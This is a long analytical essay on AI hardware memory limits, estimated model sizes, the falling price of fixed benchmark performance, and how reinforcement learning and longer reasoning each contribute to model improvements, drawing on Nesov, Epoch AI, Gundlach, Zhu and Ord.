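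His calculation of the limit begins with how long a chip takes to read its memory. An H100 needs about 20 milliseconds. Nesov assumes that the weights fill half the memory and that users' key-value caches fill the other half. If the model occupies several servers, each token passes through them in turn. Every server has to read all its weights, but only the caches of the requests that are passing through it at that moment. For N servers, the time for one pass is

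(N + 1) × T / 2

where T is the time to read a chip's full memory. Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens per second and assumes that speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass. Two H100 servers take 30 milliseconds and three take 40, so two is the limit. Together they have 1.28 terabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, half of that memory holds about 1.3 trillion parameters.

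Companies had enough training compute for much larger models. Nesov conjectures that a leading developer could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to pre-train a model for 2024. The most efficient use of that compute would have been a mixture-of-experts model with about 530 billion active and 4.2 trillion total parameters, more than three times what two H100 servers can hold. Developers therefore had to train a smaller model for longer or accept slow and expensive service, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-4.5. On five of the newer eight-chip servers, a model of the size Nesov conjectures would have generated at most 44 tokens per second.

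Rack-scale systems can serve larger models. Nvidia's GB200 rack connects 72 chips so closely that they work almost like one server, with 14 terabytes of memory. By the same formula, two racks can serve a model with about 27 trillion parameters. Nvidia introduced the racks in 2024, but Nesov expected OpenAI to have enough of them for a flagship model only in the second half of 2026.

Google and Anthropic had alternatives sooner. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic rents both TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A Trainium 2 Ultra rack has 6 terabytes of memory, several times as much as an eight-chip Nvidia server. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) report in *TPUv7* that most of the training and serving of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 ran on TPUs and Trainium. Nesov conjectures that both models had several trillion parameters, while OpenAI had to stay with the smaller GPT-5.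 On his account, the small models of 2024 and 2025 reflected a temporary hardware shortage and are not evidence that making networks larger had stopped improving performance.

The limit is not strict. One of Nesov's readers objected that DeepSeek, according to its report on V3, generates tokens on units of 320 chips spread over 40 servers. Nesov accepts that this is possible but doubts that the largest models could meet the design constraints it involves. GPT-4 would also have exceeded the limit if it had 1.8 trillion parameters. Nesov replies that OpenAI did not yet have to plan for long chains of thought, which make slow generation a bigger problem.

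The size estimates give mixed support to Nesov's account. Nikolić's bound is much higher for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.4, which fits the idea that Anthropic could run larger networks. But Li puts Opus 4.5 at about 890 billion parameters and GPT-5 at about 2 trillion, the opposite of what the account predicts. Refusals may have lowered the Opus figure, and the two ranges overlap. Nesov's own size estimates can't settle the question because he derived them partly from the memory limits.

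### Was post-training a better use of money?

Epoch AI explains GPT-5 differently. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. The new RL training methods then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the same performance costs $22 million instead of $202 million. A developer can spend some of the savings on making the model better than before.

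These round numbers are illustrative. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than the roughly $500 million it estimates for Grok 4, and the tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies by benchmark. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation overall, including experiments.

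OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time, because RL training on a larger model requires more computation per experiment and tasks that take time to design. Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

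Memory limits could explain why the model that OpenAI served was small, but they don't fully explain the lower training compute. OpenAI could have trained a small network on much more text, or trained a large one and distilled it. Epoch AI mentions distillation when it questions how much serving costs influenced the decision. However, the two explanations partly overlap. RL training requires a model to generate long attempts at each task, so servers that run a large network slowly also slow its training. A memory shortage would have been another reason to do post-training on a small model first.

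Both explanations implied that training runs would grow again. Nesov expected this once companies had installed enough large-memory systems. Epoch AI expected it because post-training would not remain a small part of total training compute. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, two such increases would make it equal to pre-training after eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

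### The models of 2026

That prediction has probably come true, although OpenAI has not published a FLOP figure. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports the head of Nvidia as saying that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so GPT-4.5 can't have used more than that. If GPT-4.5 was trained on H100s, as Nesov supposes, each of Astra's chips was about 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit training arithmetic. If both runs used their chips equally efficiently, the GPT-4.5 run would have had to last at least 2.5 times as long to match Astra's training compute.

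If 100,000 chips ran for three months at 40% of their maximum speed, they performed about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. This total is conjecture, since the length of the run and the efficiency are both guesses. It is close to what the old trend implied for GPT-5, and far below the 10^29 FLOP that another hundredfold step would have required for GPT-6. Training compute has risen again, but more slowly than between the earlier generations.

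A model trained with more compute is not necessarily larger. Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's parameter count, and OpenAI credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without saying how much went into each. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's models had started to grow before Astra. GPT-5.5 scored about ten points higher than GPT-5.4 on Li's questions, which implies roughly four times as many parameters, and Li interprets this as a real increase in size. The increase came at about the time Nesov expected OpenAI's memory shortage to ease. But training on more obscure text could also have raised the score.

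The best-known figure for Anthropic's Mythos models is 10 trillion parameters. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026) traces it to a report on the website Geeky Gadgets and found no confirmation from Anthropic. Nesov also estimates 10 trillion total parameters, with 1.3 trillion active, for the largest models of 2026, and thinks Mythos 5 is probably one of them. But he assumes both the training compute, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the ratio of total to active parameters. A model half or twice that size would also fit the hardware. Li estimates that Claude Fable 5, from the same generation, has 3.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

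Estimates of Gemini 4's size are only conjecture. Google's newest TPUs, Ironwood, come in groups of 256 with about 49 terabytes of memory in total, and in 2025 Nesov suggested that these might allow Gemini 4 to have tens of trillions of parameters. Google may not have built a model as large as its hardware could serve. Recall tests are little help even for the previous generation. Li used Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide which questions belonged in the hardest tiers, which inflates the scores of the whole Gemini 3 family. In Li's reply to the critics, estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 6.4 trillion to 40.8 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the choice of comparison models.

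| Model | Total parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 1.8 trillion | Conjectured, from rumours |
| GPT-4o (2024) | about 200 billion | Estimated from price and speed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | about 400 billion | Estimated from price and speed |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | about 7 trillion | Conjectured from training compute |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion | Estimated from obscure facts |
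| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | at least 433 billion | Estimated from famous texts |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | Estimated from obscure facts |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion | Estimated from obscure facts |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | about 10 trillion | Conjectured, from a press report and hardware |
| Gemini 4 (2026) | tens of trillions | Conjectured from hardware, before release |
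| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | unknown | Only the number of training chips is disclosed |

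## Prices for a fixed level of performance

Closed models have public prices, even though outsiders can only estimate their size. Researchers can therefore measure how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper by tracking the lowest price at which any model reaches a set benchmark score. Their estimates range from a fall of about 40% a year to a 900-fold fall. They differ mostly because researchers price either tokens or whole tasks, compare different models and cover periods of different lengths.

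### The price of running a benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the price of running each model on a whole benchmark. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages, picked the lowest price for each model, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests. They added another data point whenever a model's price changed. This gave 138 data points from 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, 109 on a set of mock AIME exams, and only 21 from 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

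They then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

log(price of the run) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × time + error

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each percentage point is harder to gain. β2 is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. For their main estimates, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price, because a cost-conscious buyer would not choose it. The table shows the factor by which prices fell each year among the remaining, cost-efficient models, with 90% intervals in brackets.

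| Benchmark | All cost-efficient models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The headline range of 5 to 10 times per year comes from the first column. The interval for SWE-bench Verified extends below 1, so those data are consistent with no fall in price. When Gundlach and colleagues put the dropped models back in, the falls were smaller on all three benchmarks (3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold). They suspect that the developers of those models prioritized other things, such as speed.

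How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold per year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixtures of experts may lower prices more for capable models. Another likely reason is that the first model to reach a new level is usually a flagship built to set records, so its price starts high and has a lot of room to fall.

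### Removing competition and hardware

Prices can fall because of thinner margins or cheaper chips as well as technical progress in the models. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, because competition should keep their prices close to cost. Among these models, the price of a fixed level of performance fell 4.6-fold per year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME.

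For hardware, the paper uses an older estimate that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% per year. That is a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 gives 3.2, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithmic progress in inference.

The result hardly changes with newer chip data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), performance per dollar has grown by 49% per year since 2023, which would leave a factor of 3.1. It barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Even if the whole doubling fell within the 19 months of the study, growth would be 55% per year, which would leave a factor of 3.0.

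However, these figures count only arithmetic, which understates the gain from newer chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives yearly growth rates of 4.6-fold for agent capacity and 2.6-fold for raw computing, which implies that useful capacity per unit of computing grew about 1.8-fold. If chips had improved at the same rate in 2024 and 2025, hardware would explain a factor of about 2.6 per year and leave only 1.7 for everything else. The measurement covers a later year, so it can't correct the threefold estimate, but it suggests that the estimate may be too high.

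Margins on open-weight models could also have shrunk. Erdil estimates that companies serving Llama 3 in 2024 charged less than twice what their chips cost to rent. Giving up that entire margin by November 2025 would have lowered prices by a factor of at most 1.55 per year. Open-weight prices fell by a factor of 3.2 per year, so a factor of about 2.1 would remain unexplained. Shrinking margins alone are therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

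Comparing the first two columns of the table gives a rough measure of competition among closed models. On GPQA-Diamond the difference is small, 5.3 compared with 4.6. On AIME, prices fell 2.5 times as fast across all models as among open-weight ones. Gundlach and colleagues attribute such gaps to shrinking margins, citing a sudden price drop among closed models with middling GPQA-Diamond scores that did not occur among open-weight models. But the intervals overlap so much that the AIME gap could be due to chance, and closed developers may also have improved their methods faster.

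The remaining threefold fall may reflect more than better algorithms in the narrow sense, because Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly, to include better training data, distillation and mixtures of experts. Overtraining would count too, since it reduces the price of a given score without changing the chips or the profit margin. Suppose a provider replaces a 30-billion-parameter model with a distilled 10-billion-parameter model that scores the same, and charges a third as much. The regression would record a threefold algorithmic gain, even though distillation is an old technique and the price doesn't include the cost of training the large teacher model.

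Mixtures of experts probably contributed a lot to lower prices. In the paper's comparison of open-weight models, they were often the cheapest way to reach high scores, while models that use all their parameters stopped improving at an error rate of about 40%. But the mixtures of experts also tended to be newer, so some of their advantage may come from better data or training.

The threefold figure also applies only to the most cost-efficient models. Across all open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 1.2 per year, which is less than the gain from hardware.

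### What a fixed budget buys

Gundlach and colleagues also measured how fast scores rise when the price of a run stays the same. They first estimated how much the logit of the score rose per year, then repeated the estimate controlling for the price of the run. If progress came entirely from spending more, the second estimate would be close to zero.

With the control, the yearly gain among cost-efficient models on GPQA-Diamond fell by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68. If a model answers 50% of the questions, its successor a year later would answer 79% at the first rate and 66% at the second. The control made less difference on the other benchmarks, where the gain fell from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME and from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified, although the SWE-bench estimates rest on only 13 data points.

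GPQA-Diamond seems to be different because the price of a run rose about four times as fast on the log scale as it did for AIME. In regressions like these, the drop in the yearly gain equals the price coefficient multiplied by the yearly rise in log price, which is 0.57 × 1.09 for GPQA-Diamond and 1.5 × 0.27 for AIME. AIME's larger coefficient means that a given proportional increase in price went with a larger improvement than on GPQA-Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues think that AIME and SWE-bench Verified may have benefited more from RL training, which does not directly make answers more expensive.

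"About half" is an association, and a run may cost more because of a larger network, a longer chain of thought or a higher margin. The result also depends on the sample. Among the seven runs that set a GPQA-Diamond record, the yearly gain was 1.00 with or without controlling for price. But the price of record-setting runs rose steadily over time, so it is hard to separate the two effects with only seven points.

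Results under a fixed budget are similar. On GPQA-Diamond, the best score available below a fixed price has levelled off. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match a $1.00 model from about three months earlier. That was a single jump, so it is weak evidence of the yearly rate of price decline.

The cost of running the record holder rose 3-fold to 18-fold per year, even as the price of each fixed score fell. If the price of a fixed score falls fivefold in a year while the cost of the record triples, the new record would have cost 15 times as much as the old one with last year's prices and methods. At the upper end of both ranges, a tenfold fall and an 18-fold rise, it would have cost 180 times as much. Such multiples are plausible, given the logarithmic gains that OpenAI found with o1.

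### Why estimates per token disagree

The fastest estimated price declines come from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI. For each performance milestone, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond, they listed the models that reached it at a new low price per million tokens and fitted a trend to those prices. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model exceeded that score for $0.12. The fitted trend for this milestone is a 40-fold fall in price per year. Across six benchmarks, the estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold per year.

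Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower. They count the tokens each model uses, so a model with cheap tokens and long answers doesn't look cheaper than it is. Their data begin later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. They also include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The last of these matters most for the 900-fold figure. It matches the milestone set by GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, for which the trend rests on four models released between May and December 2024:

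| Model | Released | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

Phi 4 explains much of the difference. Neither the period nor longer answers can, because Gundlach's data cover all of these months and none of the four models is a reasoning model. Without Phi 4, the price fell from $7.50 to $2.19 in just over four months, or about 29-fold per year. The 900-fold rate comes from extending to a full year a seven-month trend that ends with one very cheap model. Cottier's team cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

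Epoch AI has since said the series is poor evidence for reasoning models, because it doesn't account for the number of tokens used and is unusually easy to skew by training models for benchmarks. A newer Epoch AI estimate, by David Roodman and Lynette Bye, is that prices fall 13-fold per year, which is much closer to Gundlach's range.

The slowest estimated price decline comes from an economist's price index. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 64 benchmarks into a single capability score. It estimates that the price per token for models of equal capability fell by about 40% per year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A conventional index that follows each model's own price fell by only 7%.

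The difference between 40% and 7% suggests that sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. The average list price in Zhu's data rose slightly, so the whole decline in the price of a fixed level of performance came from higher capability. Half of that decline came in two months, February and September 2025. The largest contributor in September was GPT-5 nano, a cheap small model from OpenAI. Zhu found no clear change from January to July 2026.

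Better serving methods and cheaper chips should reduce the cost of running old models as well as new ones. The flat prices of old models may therefore mean that most of the gains came from the new models themselves. But providers could have kept the savings on old models as profit, and list prices don't show which explanation is right.

A 40% fall is a factor of only 1.7, compared with Gundlach's 5 to 10. One reason for the gap is that Zhu averages over every model on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. But when he followed only the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price still fell by just 37% or 57% per year, depending on the threshold. His main estimate also leaves out 2024 and includes the months of 2026 when prices were flat.

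Weighting models by use also makes a large difference. For 56 models with usage data from one marketplace in 2025, prices fell about 7-fold per year when every model counted equally and about 21-fold when models were weighted by the tokens customers bought. This suggests that the models people chose to use got cheaper faster than the average model on the market. However, the subset is small and Zhu used a different method for it, so these figures don't replace his main result.

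### The price of a completed task

Zhu also estimated the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. In the first version of his paper, he concluded that this price had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use had grown faster than token prices had fallen. He withdrew that conclusion in the revised version.

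Whether the price per task at equal capability rises or falls depends on the length of the time window. In a regression over the whole period, it rises by 36% per year. Zhu's main method instead runs the regression on a short window of months, takes the change in the last month, moves the window forward by a month and links the changes. Each year, the price more than doubles with seven-month windows but falls by 38% with 13-month windows. The task data cover less than a year and a half, so the longer windows produce results for only a handful of months. The 95% interval around each of these estimates includes zero.

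Another problem is that Artificial Analysis first published the token counts in mid-2026, and Zhu has only one measurement per model, from July or August of that year. Monthly measurements of token use would give a better answer. For now, the index can't show whether completed work became cheaper or more expensive across the market.

Comparing two models at the same score avoids some of these difficulties. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December, an 8.6-fold drop. The cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have risen about 2.9-fold.

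All of the saving in this example came from shorter reasoning. An index of token prices would have shown an almost threefold increase, even though the customer paid a third as much for the same result. A threefold saving in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold per year, the lower end of Gundlach's range. The higher token price might reflect a larger network that needs fewer steps, or a higher margin, but we can't tell which from this example. The example also covers only one pair of models on one benchmark.

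Epoch AI uses the example in a reply to Ord's argument about the recurring cost of inference scaling. It agrees that the cost can be high at first, but expects the high cost of any given task to be temporary. Ord compared the costs only of models that were among the best when they came out, so the comparison could not show how quickly other models reached the same level for less.

Epoch AI imagines a model that can build a copy of a complex web application for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold per year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold per year, it would cost $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two.

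This is a good reply for customers who can wait or whose needs stay the same. It is weaker for those who always need the most capable model, because the cost of running the top-performing model has risen even as older abilities got cheaper. These customers have moved on to harder tasks by the time each saving arrives. High costs also last longer if prices fall more slowly, which Zhu's figures suggest may have happened in early 2026.

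### What prices leave out

Prices include a profit margin, which a company can change overnight. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. This fivefold cut to the price of an existing model is about as large as the yearly fall in the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score. OpenAI may have found a much cheaper way to run Luna or decided to earn less from it.

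The prices customers pay can also change differently from list prices. Fortune (2026) reports that between 1 August and early September, the effective price fell by 38% for OpenAI and by 22% for Anthropic. Discounts, caching and a switch to cheaper models could all lower the average price customers pay, even if the cost of running a particular model stayed the same. Zhu's index uses list prices, so he expects that true prices fell faster than he estimated.

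Companies can also sell below cost. Fortune describes a price war among Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. If they subsidise the open-weight models they serve, the price of those models can fall faster than the cost of running them. Gundlach's method would count the subsidy as algorithmic progress, because it uses open-weight prices as a guide to costs and always takes the cheapest provider. That provider may also be slow, so a lower price can come with slower service.

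Equal scores also don't guarantee equal ability. A developer may train a model on material that resembles a benchmark, or the questions may leak into the training data. If either helps newer, cheaper models more than older ones, a given ability looks cheaper than it is. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in his index. Six showed patterns consistent with leaks, though differences between generations of models could produce the same patterns.

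Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated price fall. With Zhu's main method, the estimated yearly fall shrank from 40% to 29%, with an interval that includes zero. When he treated the capability scores as exact, it shrank from 59% to 32%. The ranking is a poor check on the price estimate because the index depends on how far apart the models are. If a leak makes a cheap model look almost as good as an expensive one, the estimated price of ability falls even if the two stay in the same order.

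Distilled models raise a similar concern, since they tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Phi 4 matched GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA-Diamond at about a sixtieth of the price per token. Epoch AI also has data for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Phi 4 was cheap enough to be among the cheapest models that match GPT-4o there, but it is not listed, and it may have had a lower rating or none at all. The cheapest match in December 2024 was DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48, four times the price of Phi 4. On Arena ratings, the price of GPT-4o's performance fell by about 180-fold per year rather than 900-fold, so the choice of test can matter a lot even when the starting model is the same.

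## Experiments that vary thinking time and reinforcement learning

Price data cannot separate the effects of training from those of thinking time, because each new model changes both. A more direct method is to vary how long one trained model reasons and compare it with the model it was built on. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet suits this well, because users can turn off its extended thinking or limit how many tokens that thinking uses.

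### Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking

Anson Ho and Arden Berg made this comparison in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. This is plausible because Anthropic has described 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet.

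Ho and Berg measured the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more pre-training compute the older model would have needed to reach the newer one's score. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to scores within a family of models, read off the compute matching the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the model without reasoning training. The gain was about 9 for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. For the Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

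They then compared 3.7 Sonnet's gain with thinking off to its gain with thinking on. Training and thinking contributed roughly equally. Their effects multiply, so each accounts for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain.

However, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off, and turning thinking on multiplied its output by another factor of 10 to 20. The half of the gain that Ho and Berg credited to training therefore includes some benefit from longer answers, and they acknowledged that this makes the split uncertain.

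Ord used the same data to correct for the number of tokens. He plotted scores on MATH level 5, a set of competition problems, against output tokens on a logarithmic axis. The versions of 3.7 Sonnet lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of points. At the base model's token count, this line was 6 points above the base model's score, and Ord credited that gap to RL training. The remaining 28 points came as 3.7 Sonnet's answers grew to about 30 times the length of the base model's, and he credited those to inference scaling.

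He did the same for two other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Points from RL training | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Much of Ord's disagreement with Ho and Berg comes from how they treated the extra tokens that 3.7 Sonnet writes with thinking off. On the MATH line, 30 times as many tokens adds 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase, so writing two to three times as many would add 6 to 9 points. Ho and Berg credited such gains to training, which would then account for 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 34% to 44%. Ord's method credits them to inference and leaves training with 18%. The two analyses also use different units, since Ho and Berg measured equivalent compute and Ord measured percentage points.

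Ord's method also has a weakness. Even the shortest answers from 3.7 Sonnet were longer than the base model's, so he had to extend the line beyond the data to measure the gap. This matters most on the mock AIME, where the base model scored close to zero and a straight line can't continue for long. Ord says an S-shaped curve would probably fit better there, but that with any such curve, RL would still account for much the smaller part of the gain.

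Ord also points out that he studied only one pair of models and had to assume which base Anthropic used. If Anthropic improved the base model as well, some of the points he credited to RL came from that improvement, and RL's contribution was even smaller. The comparison covers only the step from an ordinary model to a first reasoning model. Ord thinks it is more important to find out what happens between generations of reasoning models, when a developer uses ten times as much RL.

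### Why the split depends on the order

Ord's 82% depends on adding RL training first and longer reasoning second. The MATH results can be arranged to show what happens with each change alone and with both together:

| | Base model's number of tokens | 30 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL training | 0 (starting point) | unknown |
| After RL training | +6 points | +34 points |

How much the base model would gain from 30 times as many tokens is unknown. The gain may be close to zero if, as Ord argues, a model needs RL training to make good use of a very long chain of thought.

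Suppose the base model gains nothing from the extra tokens. If we add the tokens first, they contribute 0 points, and RL training then contributes all 34. Inference scaling, which got 82% of the credit when RL training came first, now gets none. RL training alone adds 6 points, and the other 28 require both changes, so we can't attribute them to either one.

The base model could probably gain something, for example by attempting each problem many times and taking the most common answer. If it gained 10 points this way, adding the tokens first would credit 10 points to inference and 24 to RL. Of those 24 points, 6 would come from RL alone and 18 would require both. The Shapley value, a common compromise in game theory, averages the credit from the two orders. If the base model gains nothing from the extra tokens, this method gives RL training 20 points and longer reasoning 14. But it is only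 a convention for dividing the credit and adds no information about how the model works.

Ord's order is the right one for questions about cost. A customer who limited 3.7 Sonnet to the base model's answer length would lose 28 of the 34 points, and would have to pay for the extra tokens on every use to get them back. The opposite order is right for a developer deciding whether to do RL training at all, because without it nearly the whole improvement might disappear, including the part that comes from longer answers.

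### How much RL training equals how much thinking

Forecasts depend on how much additional RL training would improve models. To estimate this in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord uses two OpenAI charts that plot o1's AIME accuracy, one against RL training compute and the other against compute per answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the logarithmic compute axes, but Ord infers that each axis covers about a hundredfold increase.

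According to his readings, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He describes the RL slope as almost exactly half the inference slope. At half the slope, the same improvement takes four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, so he concludes that 10,000 times more RL training is needed to match 100 times more inference.

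The readings give a figure smaller than 10,000-fold. Over two tenfold increases in compute, inference added 60 points, or 30 per increase, and RL added 33 points, or 16.5 per increase. At RL's rate, a gain of 60 points takes 60/16.5 = 3.64 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much compute. The 10,000-fold figure requires RL to add exactly 15 points per tenfold increase.

A straight line may not be the right shape, though. Ord thinks the points probably lie on the middle part of an S-curve. If both curves are straight on the logit scale, the same readings give about 11,000-fold. He also uses a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, in which RL compute increased 10,000-fold over the training of o1 and o3 together and accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%. The same two calculations can be made for that chart:

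| Chart | RL increase for 20% to 80%, straight line | RL increase for 20% to 80%, S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | about 4,300-fold | about 11,000-fold |
| o3 | about 7,400-fold | about 4,500-fold |

All four results are in the thousands or just above, so 10,000 is a fair order of magnitude for these charts, though near the top of the range. Small errors in reading the charts can change the results a great deal. If each end of o1's RL curve were off by three points, the straight-line result could be anywhere from about 1,200-fold to 28,000-fold.

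Some of the gains on the RL curve may also come from longer reasoning, because answers tend to get longer during RL training unless the developer prevents it. If OpenAI let o1's answers grow, some of the rise from 33% to 66% came from extra thinking, and the return to RL at a fixed answer length was even lower than Ord estimates.

He comes closest to a test across generations by comparing o1, o3 and GPT-5. By his rule, ten times more RL should improve performance about as much as three times more inference. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 for the same performance. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL as o3.

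These comparisons are consistent with the rule, but they don't isolate the effect of RL. Outsiders don't know how much RL training GPT-5 received. Ho and Berg also think it very possible that o3 started from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, in which case a better base model explains part of the saving. Ord warned in his earlier essay that people who compare public releases credit RL with improvements from other sources. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL and run each copy with several token limits.

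Even with such poor returns, the early increases in RL were well worth their cost. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model and $1 billion on running it, and RL takes 1% as much compute as pre-training. A tenfold increase in RL adds about $90 million to the cost of training. By Ord's rule, the model can then reach the same scores with a third of the tokens, which saves about $670 million in running costs.

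If RL already takes as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. The company would spend another $4.5 billion to save the same $670 million, so it would break even only if it spent almost seven times as much on running the model as on training it. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI was already using as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to doing the same, and he expected cheap RL scaling to end after about one more tenfold increase.

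Ord also cites estimates that the usual hundredfold increase in pre-training compute between GPT generations is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference. By his rule, achieving the same gain through RL would take 1,000,000 times more RL. He estimates that developers had already increased RL by that much by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. A second increase of the same size would make training about a million times more expensive.

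### Why RL may learn slowly

The returns may be poor because RL gives the model little information to learn from. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), another essay by Ord, compares how many bits of information pre-training and RL provide. In pre-training, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each correct token provides at most about 16 bits. Later in training, the next token is often easy to predict, and Ord estimates that each one provides about 3 bits.

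In RL with a pass-or-fail result, the model learns only at the end whether the whole attempt succeeded. This gives it at most 1 bit of information per attempt, and only if it succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and to 0.08 at 1%. Ord assumes that attempts were more than 10,000 tokens long when OpenAI trained o1, so each token provided less than 0.0001 bits. For long programming tasks he guesses a million tokens per attempt, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. On these figures, pre-training, at 3 bits per token, provides at least 30,000 times more information per token than RL did for o1, and at least 3 million times more than RL on long programming tasks.

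The essay *Bits per sample* writes this as a product:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Longer attempts reduce the first factor, and a success rate far from 50% reduces the second. The developer can raise the second factor by giving partial credit or scoring intermediate steps. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that the models that score intermediate reasoning also take compute to run.

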